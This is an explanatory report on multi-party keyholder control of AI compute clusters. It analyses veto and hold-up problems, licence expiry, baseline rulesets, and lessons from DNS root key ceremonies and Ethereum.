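# The veto problem in multi-party control of AI compute

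## What multi-party control of AI compute is, and where the veto comes from

Multi-party control of AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which a large cluster of AI chips runs a job only after several independent parties have approved it. "Compute" means computing power, and a cluster is a set of chips, usually thousands in one data centre, that work together as a single machine. Each party, called a keyholder, holds a cryptographic key and approves a job by signing it. The aim is that no company or government can use the cluster alone. The veto problem is that a keyholder who can stop misuse can also stop legitimate work, ask for something in return for a signature, or delay the response to an emergency.

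### Why clusters are a point of control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of why compute can be governed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, and four features make them governable. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A chip's owner can keep other people from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure the work they do. And the supply chain depends on a handful of firms. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, Aguirre (2025) notes that ASML alone makes the machines that etch AI chips and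 that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of exporting states) controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. State-of-the-art AI chips are also rare, making up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips by an estimate Belfield helped make, so states could control them without affecting ordinary computing.

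The same features help whoever already owns the clusters. Owners tend to restrict access to a resource that is easy to meter and to deny, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collectively governed AI, and a few organizations hold frontier-scale training capacity. Smaller firms, public institutions and even governments then struggle to escape their dependence on those few, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which approaches the issue from European rights law.

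Giving the clusters to one government only moves the problem. Belfield ranks three ways of organizing frontier AI development by how well each resists misuse, which includes using AI to concentrate power or weaken a democracy. A project run by a US-led group of allies comes first, private companies second and a single nation's project last. The ranking is a judgement, and Belfield concedes that the field has no consensus on the question.

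Requiring several keys is mostly a precaution against what the owner of a very large cluster could do later. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought control over compute was fairly widely distributed, and they saw no sign that the big providers used their position for political ends. The case for several keys also applies only to the frontier. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the compute needed for any given capability every year, and keys on the biggest clusters do little about a dangerous model that somebody can train on a small one.

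### The proposals

The idea of spreading control over a cluster's "start switch" goes back to Sastry and colleagues. They proposed modifying AI chips, and the software that drives them, so that the chips begin processing only when every party has signed the workload. This would use a multisignature protocol, a cryptographic procedure in which an approval counts only once all the required signatures are present. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the keys and use them as digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the riskiest training runs and inference jobs (running a model after training). They considered the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They also recognized the veto problem. Spreading control makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge consequences for everyone else, but it could "concentrate enormous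 power" in each party that has a veto.

A precedent for multi-party control of AI compute is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when more than one authorized person takes part. A similar lock on a cluster would make it harder for one party to misuse it alone. But the people who open a nuclear lock serve one government under one command, while a cluster's keyholders would hold keys because their interests differ. A nuclear arsenal also does most of its job, deterrence, while locked, whereas a locked cluster is useless.

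Aguirre bases shared control on metered licences. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, permits a fixed amount of training or inference, and the chips need fresh permission once the user has spent it. If the amounts are small, the governor can turn a model off by not sending another licence. In a footnote, Aguirre adds that the chips could demand signed messages from "N of M different governors", but develops the idea no further, leaving open who the governors are, how many must sign and what happens when they disagree. The idea differs from the 2024 proposal in two ways that matter for a veto. The other governors can outvote a reluctant one, and because permission lapses, a refusal can stop a job halfway as well as keep it from starting.

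Other versions differ in how many parties must sign. Belfield keeps the requirement that all parties approve a frontier training run, and calls this "akin to distributing a veto". Petrie and colleagues, as described in Ansari's review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), would have chips operate under licences that need the approval of all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead relies on a fixed rule, with devices that stop training once a model exceeds a capability threshold. Nobody can bargain over such a rule while a job is running, but someone has to write and revise it, and if several parties must agree to a revision, each of them can veto it.

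No multi-party control system is known to run on AI compute. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found no prototype of multi-party signing for training runs. Ansari graded the idea "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility grades, which covers concepts without a clear path to implementation. Ansari lists open technical questions (how to manage the keys, how much delay the signing adds) and institutional ones (who chooses the signatories, what to do when one does not respond).

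Cryptography is the easy part of multi-party control, because blockchain systems already use threshold signing. This method splits a private key among several parties so that a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, and no party ever reconstructs the whole key. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it is the most widely deployed use of multi-party computation in blockchain. Intel also sells a product that uses remote licensing by a single company to control access to processor features. Nobody has shown the two working together on a training cluster with independent institutions holding the keys, so anyone who drafts such an arrangement has to reason from theory and from other systems that need several approvals.

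### Who can authorize and who can block

Under an m-of-n rule, any m of the n keyholders can authorize a job. If k keyholders withhold approval, n − k remain, and the job fails if n − k is smaller than m. The smallest k for which this happens is n − m + 1, and a group of that size is called a blocking coalition. With five keyholders, a blocking coalition has three members under a 3-of-5 rule, two under 4-of-5, and one under 5-of-5.

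| Rule | Who can authorize | Smallest blocking coalition | Absences the rule tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | any 3 | any 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | any 4 | any 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | all 5 | any 1 | 0 |

With n keyholders, the number needed to authorize work and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, which is six for five keyholders. Requiring one more signature to protect against misuse therefore lowers by one the number of keyholders needed to block legitimate work. Under 3-of-5, three colluding keyholders, or a thief with three stolen keys, can run anything on the cluster. Under 5-of-5, the thief needs all five keys, but a single keyholder can shut down the cluster by refusing to sign.

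Strictly, a veto is the power of a single keyholder to prevent an action, and of the rules in the table only 5-of-5 grants one. In practice, keyholders can also gain a veto under the other rules when some of them are unable to sign. If one keyholder under a 4-of-5 rule loses its signing equipment for a month, all four remaining keyholders must sign, so each has a veto until the fifth returns. The same thing happens under 3-of-5 when two keyholders are unable to sign. Whether anyone has a veto therefore depends on both the rule in the agreement and who can sign that day.

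### Safety, liveness and the cluster that never runs

Computer science calls the two things a drafter wants here safety and liveness. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, found that proving a program made of several simultaneous processes correct meant proving both types of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In the paper's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. To prove this, Lamport could allow runs in which one process gets every turn and the other never moves, because such runs cannot break a safety property. He had to exclude them to prove liveness. A keyholder who never signs is like the process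 that never moves.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives formal definitions of safety and liveness. It treats the history of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of histories that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every history that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a history that satisfies P, so the required event can still happen however long the wait has been. One of the paper's examples of liveness is guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets served. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The requirement "this cluster runs every legitimate job and no other" therefore splits into a ban on running other jobs, which is a safety property,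 and an obligation to run every legitimate job, which is a liveness property.

For a cluster, safety means that the keyholders authorize no misuse, and liveness means that they authorize legitimate use in time. Safety in this sense is narrower than "AI safety". Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require something to happen. A cluster that is always powered off is therefore perfectly safe but useless, and it would get the highest possible score if arrangements were judged only by the misuse they prevent.

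Liveness requires only that something good eventually happens, so no finite delay proves that a keyholder has broken a promise to answer "eventually". A keyholder in the third month of a review has not formally broken that promise. A requirement to answer "in time" therefore needs a numerical limit, such as "no complete request waits more than ten days". Because a breach of this clause occurs at an identifiable moment, the clause is a safety property under the 1985 definition, and an auditor can check it.

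### What a veto costs

Imagine a cluster with five keyholders: the company that operates it, the regulators of two countries, an independent auditor and an international body.

A party can use its veto to hold up legitimate work as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Suppose a 5-of-5 rule requires all five parties to approve each job, and a group of hospitals has booked six weeks of compute to train a model that reads heart scans. Nobody thinks the job is dangerous. But one country's regulator, on orders from its ministry, has stopped signing anything until the other country gives way in a dispute over steel tariffs. The hospitals lose their six weeks, though they have no part in the dispute and can do nothing to end it.

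Withholding a needed approval to obtain a concession is known as hold-up. For example, the operating company wants to start a commercial training run and loses $2 million for each day the chips sit idle. The second country's regulator could plausibly take thirty days to review the run. An official tells the company that the review would go faster if the country's universities got a tenth of the cluster's time for free. A thirty-day delay would cost the company $60 million, so it is better off accepting any demand that costs less. The company agrees, the run starts on schedule, and the log shows five signatures and no refusal.

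The keyholders have meanwhile relaxed the rule to 4-of-5. On a holiday weekend, a computer worm spreads through hospital networks, and the defenders want to use the cluster to find the flaw and test a patch. Three keyholders sign within the hour. The auditor's signing officer is on a long flight, and the international body keeps its signing device on a network that the worm has taken down. Two absences are a blocking coalition under 4-of-5, so the work doesn't start until Monday, even though no keyholder refused. An emergency override requiring only three signatures would have avoided the delay, but it would also let three keyholders use the cluster whenever somebody declares an emergency.

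Safety holds in all of these cases because nobody misused anything. In the extraction case, liveness holds too, because the job ran on time. A drafter who tests only for safety and liveness will therefore miss hold-up that violates neither.

### Why a signature is missing

The hardware detects only that a signature has not arrived, not why. The reason matters because a measure that fixes one kind of refusal can make another worse.

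A keyholder may refuse in good faith because they judge the job to be a misuse or cannot tell whether it is. If the keyholder is right, the refusal is what the arrangement is for. If the keyholder is wrong, the remedy is better evidence, such as test results, a fuller description of the job or an outside opinion. Sastry and colleagues note that keyholders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but some of the details may be trade secrets or personal data. A keyholder who sees little of a run has good reason to refuse often. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a claim about a run without disclosing the data behind it. Fines for good-faith refusals would be a mistake, since they would punish the judgement that the keyholder is there to supply.

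Evidence that a job is harmless will not change the decision of a keyholder who already knows this and refuses for gain. The remedy has to reduce what the keyholder gains by refusing. It may be a rule that lets the other keyholders supply enough signatures without this one, a duty to give reasons that a third party can examine, or a ban on side deals with a penalty for breaking it.

Deputies, spare keys, a weekend duty officer and a stated rule for what happens when the time runs out all help when a keyholder is unreachable, while arguments and penalties do not. A rule that counts silence as consent would have released the cluster on that holiday weekend. But it would also let an attacker get a forbidden job approved without stealing a key or corrupting anyone, by cutting a few keyholders off from the network until the deadline passes.

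A keyholder can also easily disguise one kind of refusal as another. One who wants a concession can claim to have safety concerns or a broken connection. An easy partial remedy is to require every keyholder to reply to every request by a fixed date, with either a signature or a signed refusal that gives reasons. Silence then suggests a fault or a breach of the agreement, and after a few years the parties can check the log to see whether one party's doubts tend to arise during its trade negotiations. Such a pattern would not prove a motive, and a patient keyholder who refuses only occasionally, always with a plausible reason, will probably get away with it.

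## Deciding what needs a signature and what happens when signatures do not come

Two choices determine whether a missing signature stops anything, and a drafter can make both before deciding how many keyholders to have. The first is whether keyholders sign every job, a licence that expires, or only changes to rules that the chips enforce on their own. The second is what the chips do by default when signatures do not arrive.

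### What the keyholders sign

Requiring signatures for every job, as the start switch of Sastry and colleagues does, gives keyholders the closest control but also the most chances to refuse. On a 5-of-5 cluster that starts 400 jobs a year, each keyholder has 400 chances to ask for a favour in return for signing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a narrower version, in which chips require a signature only for certain kinds of training run and start everything else without one. In both versions, keyholders have no control over a job once it is running.

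A licence that expires lets the parties change their minds later. A stop order would be simpler, but a chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and can block the order. Refusing to renew a licence is therefore the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely, according to the same work.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains how a chip could enforce this. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each keep a counter that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get a licence, a circuit sends out a random number, which the licensing authority signs. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed allowance to its counter. Each operation subtracts one, and at zero the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls. Each licence works only for the random number it was issued for, so the owner cannot reuse it. If somebody destroys every copy of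 the signing keys, the chips never run again, so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. The danger is greater under a 5-of-5 rule, because the cluster would stop permanently if even one keyholder lost its key for good.

The drafter must also decide how long a licence lasts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if chips need a new licence every three months, operators can ignore a change in the rules for up to three months. Very frequent renewals, however, burden the operators. Petrie suggests a period of days, long enough to restore a broken network connection. An earlier Petrie design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), lets a chip store several unused licences so that work does not stop while it waits for a new one. Such a stock also protects the operator against hold-up,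 since a cluster with thirty days of licences can keep running for thirty days while the operator bargains. But the keyholders cannot stop misuse they discover during those thirty days, so the drafter has to choose one number that sets both the operator's protection and the keyholders' delay.

If a licence counts operations instead of days, an operator can leave chips idle and save the unused permission for later. *Technical Options* suggests usage reports as a partial remedy.

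Licences for individual devices also let a keyholder single out one user. Rules usually apply to everyone alike, so a drafter who fears discrimination may prefer the third option, in which keyholders sign only changes to the rules and the chips check each job themselves. The regulator in the steel dispute could not then block the heart-scan job. However, a rule can test only what a chip can observe. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, note that misuse often depends on what somebody later does with a result. A chip can count the operations in a training run but cannot tell a vaccine project from a weapons project that performs the same calculation.

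A drafter will probably combine the three, using rules for whatever the chips can check, expiring licences for the largest clusters and a signature per job for a short list of dangerous runs. The thresholds can also differ by type of change. *Technical Options* describes a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for moving a setting within a fixed range. In that design an update can also change who signs later updates. If ordinary rule changes need four of five signatures but a new list of keyholders needs only three, three keyholders can replace the other two and then pass anything they like. Changes to the list and to the thresholds should therefore need at least as many signatures as any other change.

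### Who gains from each default

The default determines what each keyholder gets if negotiations fail, and a keyholder who is content with that can afford to wait.

Suppose three blocs of states, A, B and C, must all sign any change to the rules. A wants a lower limit on the size of training runs, while B and C like the present limit. If the old rules continue until replaced, B and C can keep the present limit by doing nothing, and A has to persuade them or pay them to change it. If the rules expire and the chips then lock, A can refuse to renew the old limit, and B and C have to choose between A's limit and locked chips. Lock-down therefore gives a bloc that wants change more leverage than continuation does, whether it wants a lower limit or a higher one.

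How much a lock-down favours those who refuse to sign depends on what each bloc would lose. Say A owns 5% of the chips, B owns 60% and C owns 35%. A day of lock-down idles twelve times as many chips in B as in A, so A can hold out much longer. States with few chips may find this attractive, since they otherwise have little say over AI. But an auditor or international body that holds a key and owns no chips could shut down everyone else's while losing almost nothing itself.

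Falling back to a limited level of computing lies between the two. If one party refuses, the others lose the difference between full and limited use, and the smaller that difference, the less leverage a refusal gives.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Letting operators decline updates is enough to create one, because they will install only those that widen their options. After a serious accident, the rules might start with a ban on every workload above a moderate size and then gain exceptions one at a time. Only those who want to do more would then have to collect signatures. The drawbacks are that nobody can force operators to install a repair, and that better algorithms may make runs below the old size limit dangerous.

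### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed design in their Appendix A. The factory stores every keyholder's public key in each chip. They call the keyholders "approvers" and expect them to be major states or groups of states. To change the rules, every keyholder must sign a new version of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Each version has an expiry date, three months ahead in their example, and a clock on the chip counts down to it. If the operator has installed nothing newer by that date, the chip locks. A fraction of the keyholders, such as a majority, can sign an extension that keeps the current version valid.

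Because every keyholder must sign, no group can write rules for its own political benefit. But this also means the keyholder most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. A larger set of keyholders will generally include one more willing to take risks, and will take longer to agree. Small states could share one key to keep the number of keyholders down.

A supermajority vote would be faster, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject it unless each can block a change alone. Otherwise the other members could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or force that country to share its technology. If passing a rule takes k of n votes, Aarne and Petrie say a state needs n − k votes to block it alone. It actually needs n − k + 1, because with n − k the other members would still hold the k votes required to pass the rule.

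The expiry date forces operators to install new versions. Without it, a state could agree to a stricter rule but delay installing it until everyone else had, leaving its chips as the only ones free to break the rule. The first versions might last only a month so that fixes arrive quickly. Later versions could last longer, or shorter if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent revision.

Expiry also creates the hostage problem. If the keyholders cannot agree on the next version and nobody can extend the present one, every chip locks, so each keyholder can extract large concessions for its signature. The threat is weaker when the refusing state would lose its own chips too. It is strongest when that state has secretly found a way around the locks, because it can then refuse every update and keep using its chips after the others' have locked.

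Letting the old rules continue would not remove this danger. A state that has found a flaw in the firmware can withhold its signature from the repair, and the others stay bound by rules that it no longer obeys. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could lead key states to reject any agreement built on enforced rules. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. The chips would prove to other states what they had run, nobody could lock them, and a state that caught another cheating could drop its own restrictions at once. But such an agreement would give no one the power to block misuse before it happens.

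### How many should be able to extend the old rules

The simplest solution to the hostage problem is to let any single keyholder extend the current version, so that the chips lock only if every keyholder withholds a signature. But this gives each bloc a new way to cheat. Suppose all three blocs sign a stricter version after learning of a new danger, and bloc A also secretly signs an extension of the previous version for some of its own data centres. The old version on those chips has a valid signature and has not expired, and the chips cannot detect that a newer version exists. A can therefore keep training under rules it has publicly agreed to abandon.

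Requiring a majority makes the secret extension harder, since A now needs an accomplice. But with three blocs, a majority is two, so any two can refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Worse, because an extension is a signed file, two blocs could sign one, load it on their own chips and withhold it from the third bloc, so that only the third bloc's chips would lock. Aarne and Petrie do not discuss this possibility.

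The extension rule is another m-of-n rule, and it has the same trade-off as the rule for authorizing jobs. Each extra signature that an extension needs makes a secret one harder and a lock-down easier. For three keyholders who must all sign any change to the rules, the options are these:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can lock the chips by refusing | Who can stay on the old rules in secret |
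|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 3 together | any 1 |
| 2 | any 2 | any 2 |
| 3 | any 1 | all 3 together |

Aarne and Petrie propose two technical remedies for secret extensions. First, chips could prove to outsiders which version they run and refuse to go back to an earlier one. That works for chips that outsiders can reach, but a state can claim that a shipment went missing and run those chips in a hidden data centre. Second, each keyholder could keep its signing key inside a tamper-proof processor that numbers every signature and will not produce two that conflict. They leave the details to further research. Proving that a keyholder has not signed something is hard in general, and according to *Technical Options* it would probably take evidence from every device that contains the key.

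They also acknowledge that some people may want a group of keyholders to be able to hold the system hostage. Two blocs could use that threat to press a third for a fairer share of the benefits or for more safety. The hardware cannot distinguish this use from plain extortion.

### A floor under the chips

A baseline ruleset is a limited set of permissions that a chip falls back to when its rules or its licence expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no keyholder can take it away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two kinds of computing that the ruleset could cover. One is any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, provided the chips can confirm that the cluster's outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger one. The other is specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model running with particular safeguards,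 or a common simulation.

The floor reduces the most a signer can get for a signature. The company that lost $2 million for each idle day would have paid almost $60 million to avoid a thirty-day delay. If approved services could still earn $1.5 million a day under the baseline, the same delay would cost $15 million, and the company would have no reason to pay more than that to avoid it.

It also changes which voting rules states can accept. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might not need a separate extension procedure, since expiry would no longer be a disaster. They also suggest that states might even give up their veto over new rules, because a state that lost the vote could fall back to the baseline. They doubt that major states would accept this for frontier research, where falling back would mean staying behind indefinitely.

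If nobody can revoke a right, any mistake in it is permanent. If engineers find a loophole in the baseline, operators can exploit it by letting their licences lapse and staying at the baseline. A model signed as safe may turn out to be dangerous years later. If each state can sign workloads for itself, it can write its own exemptions. The baseline is also hard to set, because a generous one leaves little to govern and a very low one is almost a lock-down. Aarne and Petrie consider the whole idea technically very challenging for early versions.

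An early agreement could take a cruder approach and require signatures only for training clusters, exempting those that run existing services. Hospitals, for example, would keep their AI tools during a dispute. But the keyholders would have to trust or inspect the owners of the exempt clusters, who could try to use them for training.

### The case for keeping the veto

Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately leaving the hostage problem unsolved. If every keyholder can halt the industry, AI development goes ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. They think some people would find that justified, since AI's consequences could reach everyone and might include human extinction. They consider the idea most workable if the veto covers only chips for research and development, and chips that serve users fall back to a baseline.

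The argument for requiring unanimity is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse. A government that fears a new kind of model has a real claim to be heard before another country trains it, and a majority vote would let others accept that risk on its behalf. Having permission expire every three months also prevents development from continuing by default.

But a keyholder may refuse to sign a three-month renewal for reasons other than risk, such as a tariff or an election, and the chips will still lock. The consent is also incomplete, because countries without a key have no say, and small states that share one key have to settle their own disagreements before they can sign. Locking the chips also has worldwide consequences, for instance when researchers need them to defend against an attack, so the same principle of consent would require everyone's agreement to lock them.

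The worst case is still a state that can evade the lock, because a universal veto would halt the states that obey and leave the evader free, which defeats the purpose of requiring consent. A universal veto therefore makes sense only if the parties are confident in the hardware and can keep everyday services running without it. Neither condition holds today, so a first agreement would do better to limit the single-party veto to a short list of the most dangerous training runs.

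### One signature for every chip

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes a very different kind of veto. He wanted a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years if AI systems came close to causing a catastrophe, but would turn to it only if legal liability for harm proved too weak. Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could authorize one without authorizing all of them.

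This prevents a keyholder from cutting off one company or country, or selling approval to a single customer. The regulator who held up the hospitals would have had to stop its own country's clusters along with everyone else's. Buterin also sees the arrangement as protection against the military exemptions that a legal shutdown order would invite. He suggests that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. The same requirement would help with the extensions in Aarne and Petrie's design, because two blocs could no longer sign an extension and keep it to themselves.

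However, each refusal then stops far more computing. A keyholder who suspects that one cluster is designing a weapon must either halt AI computing across the world or let the cluster continue, and in most cases it will sign. The scheme can impose a global pause but offers almost no protection against ordinary misuse, so a drafter who wants both needs a second mechanism.

The large stakes probably discourage petty demands, since a body that stopped the world's data centres over a minor grievance would anger everyone. But the same stakes make a serious threat far more valuable. Any one of the three bodies, or a government that controlled one of them, could make such a threat.

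Signatures can also be late by accident. Three required signatures a week come to 156 a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its deadline, independently of the others, the probability of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14%. A grace period of a few weeks would remove most of that risk, but it would also delay a pause that the bodies wanted immediately.

### Few to stop, many to start

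Many people's first instinct is to require many keyholders to start a dangerous job and few to stop it. This is sound for a training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so a mistaken stop leads to some idle days and a little repeated work, while a mistaken decision to continue may produce something that nobody can take back.

The hardware limits how a drafter can write the rule for stopping a run. In practice, keyholders stop a job by not renewing its permission, so the renewal rule determines how many of them it takes to end a run. If four of five must sign each week's licence, any two can end the run by refusing, and if all five must sign, any one can. The threshold for starting can be different, so an agreement could require four signatures to begin a large run and five to renew it each week.

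Aarne and Petrie describe a licensing scheme meant to prevent abuse by governments. A chip would run with a licence from any one of several major states, so it could be disabled only if all of them refused. This has the same effect as reverse consensus, the rule that a decision takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. The scheme protects users well, but it controls misuse badly because a company needs only one friendly government.

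If one keyholder can stop work but resuming it takes four or five signatures, the stop lasts until enough keyholders agree, so a precaution can become a permanent veto. The veto is also cheap to use, because the keyholder who stops a run pays nothing for the idle chips.

One answer is to let each veto expire. The chips could accept a weekly licence with five signatures at any time, or with four signatures once ten days have passed since the last licence expired. A worried keyholder would then have ten days to present evidence to the others, and could block the licence for longer only by convincing one of them. It could still refuse every renewal, which would leave the cluster idle for ten days out of every seventeen, so the agreement would have to limit how many times a year each keyholder can refuse. This arrangement suits training, where ten days is a short delay, but not emergencies such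 as an attack on a hospital network.

### When a keyholder is simply absent

Negotiation does not help when a keyholder is absent rather than refusing to sign, and the best evidence on how to cope comes from the internet's domain name system. This system turns names into addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. All of these signatures depend on one master key. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, keeps the key in special hardware at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the key, so five would have to be missing to block a signing. The officers must all be independent of ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

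The officers meet for a ceremony about four times a year and sign three months' worth of material in advance. According to Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA's services, every problem in the first ten years was solved on the day of the ceremony, but then two crises occurred within three months.

The first was mechanical. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff went to replace a lock and found that the safe would not open because the bolt did not move, even though the lock registered the right combination. Locksmiths drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off the lock's anti-burglary defences. According to a participant's account, APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), everyone had expected the work to take a few hours. The officers had travelled to California, and staff worried, among other things, that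 they would fly home before the safe opened. The ceremony took place four days late.

Internet users did not notice the postponement, because the officers were signing material for April to June and still had about six weeks to do it. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) also mentions a complete replica of the facility in Virginia as a fallback. Spare officers would not have helped, because the same steel door blocked all of them. A cluster with five keyholders who all depend on one data network or one brand of signing device has the same weakness, whatever its m-of-n rule.

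The pandemic was harder to deal with because officers could not travel to the next ceremony, due on 23 April in Virginia. IANA had spread them around the world to make collusion difficult. Some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government and company restrictions, as Davies explained in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020). In a disaster, the facilities could operate without the minimum number of officers, but nobody had clearly defined when that exception would apply. IANA considered options from mild to severe. The most severe, which the domain industry news site Domain Incite called the nuclear option, was to stop signing the root zone altogether.

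In the end, four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four ICANN staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for them. IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo, held it on the planned date with seven people in the building, and let the officers follow by video and interrupt if they saw something wrong. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the group also signed nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again in 2020. IANA still handed over the signatures three months at a time and delivered the last of them in November, as Pavez, its cryptographic key manager, confirmed (2020).

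The ceremony succeeded, but it weakened the independence the officers were meant to provide. Three credentials were enough to use the key, and for a time employees of a single organization held four and also controlled the building. When Davies raised the idea of using officers' credentials without the officers, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN limited the damage by using separate custodians, broadcasting the ceremony live to the public and getting its board's approval. Those safeguards are better at exposing secret use of the key than at preventing it.

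Some of this applies to AI clusters. Signing in advance is the easiest protection against absent signers, and the clearest lesson of both crises is that the stock of advance signatures should outlast the longest plausible interruption. A drafter should also specify in advance when stand-ins may act, who they are and when their authority ends. IANA's current *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has separate headings for unavailable facilities, unavailable officers and a high risk of prolonged unavailability.

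The comparison has limits. The root officers sign routine material, so signing nine months in advance did little harm. Nine months of advance licences for a training cluster would leave the keyholders unable to stop any training until the licences ran out. They could deposit the licences with a custodian who releases a portion each month, as IANA did, but the custodian would then control the cluster. No one at the ceremonies had a reason to bargain either, so the root system's record of surviving jammed safes and closed borders is little evidence of how such a system would handle officers who refuse on purpose.

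Ethereum handles absent voters by reducing their voting weight rather than by using stand-ins. Validators lock up a deposit and vote on the order of transactions, with votes weighted by the size of the deposit. A block of transactions becomes final once validators with two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it, so nothing becomes final if validators with more than a third are offline. After more than four voting rounds without a final block, about 25 minutes, a process called the inactivity leak begins. Validators who do not vote lose part of their deposits, and the losses speed up the longer the interruption lasts, while those who keep voting lose nothing to the leak. Suppose validators with 60 units are voting and validators with 40 are missing. Once the missing deposits have shrunk to 30, the voters hold 60 of 90, which is two thirds, and blocks become final again.

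A cluster could apply the same principle without money by reducing the voting weight of a keyholder who does not respond. Suppose there are five keyholders of weight one, and four fifths of the total weight must sign. If only three are available, they hold three fifths and cannot authorize work at first. If the weights of the two absent keyholders gradually fall to three eighths each, the total drops to 3.75, so the three hold four fifths and can authorize work again. The decay should take days or weeks, depending on how long a keyholder might be out of reach.

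Ethereum treats validators who are offline the same as those who withhold their votes on purpose. That would be a serious flaw in a system where keyholders are supposed to use their judgement, because a keyholder who kept refusing to sign for a good reason would lose its voting weight. Counting a signed refusal as a response solves this, because then only keyholders who don't respond lose weight.

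A network that splits in two is more dangerous. Each half of Ethereum treats the other as absent and gradually reduces its deposits, until each half can declare its own version of the record final. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by cutting two of the five keyholders off from the cluster and waiting for their weights to fall until the remaining three, or three stolen keys, are enough. A minimum weight limits this. If no weight can fall below one half, the total in the example never drops below four, so three keyholders hold at most three quarters of it and cannot authorize anything. This protects the cluster from that attack, but it also keeps the cluster off for as long as two keyholders are really gone.

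## Choosing how many keyholders must agree

After deciding what the keyholders sign and what the chips do without a signature, the drafter chooses m, the number of signatures needed to authorize a job. Each additional required signature prevents some misuse but also blocks some legitimate work. The drafter can estimate both effects from a guess at how often keyholders make mistakes.

### Two kinds of mistake

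Suppose five keyholders review every request for the cluster. Each one approves 10% of misuse requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both rates are guesses, because nobody has measured how well institutions judge AI workloads.

Under a 5-of-5 rule, a misuse gets through only if all five keyholders are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A legitimate request gets through only if all five are right, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of legitimate requests fail. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a misuse gets through if at least four keyholders are wrong. Exactly four can be wrong in five ways, each with a probability of 0.1^4 × 0.9, and adding the case where all five are wrong gives a total probability of 0.046%.

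| Rule | Misuse that gets through | Legitimate requests turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.018% | 2.6% |

Requiring four of five signatures instead of three cuts the misuse that gets through by a factor of about 19, and requiring all five cuts it by a further factor of 46. But on a cluster that receives 400 legitimate requests a year, a 3-of-5 rule blocks about 3 of them, 4-of-5 about 33 and 5-of-5 about 164.

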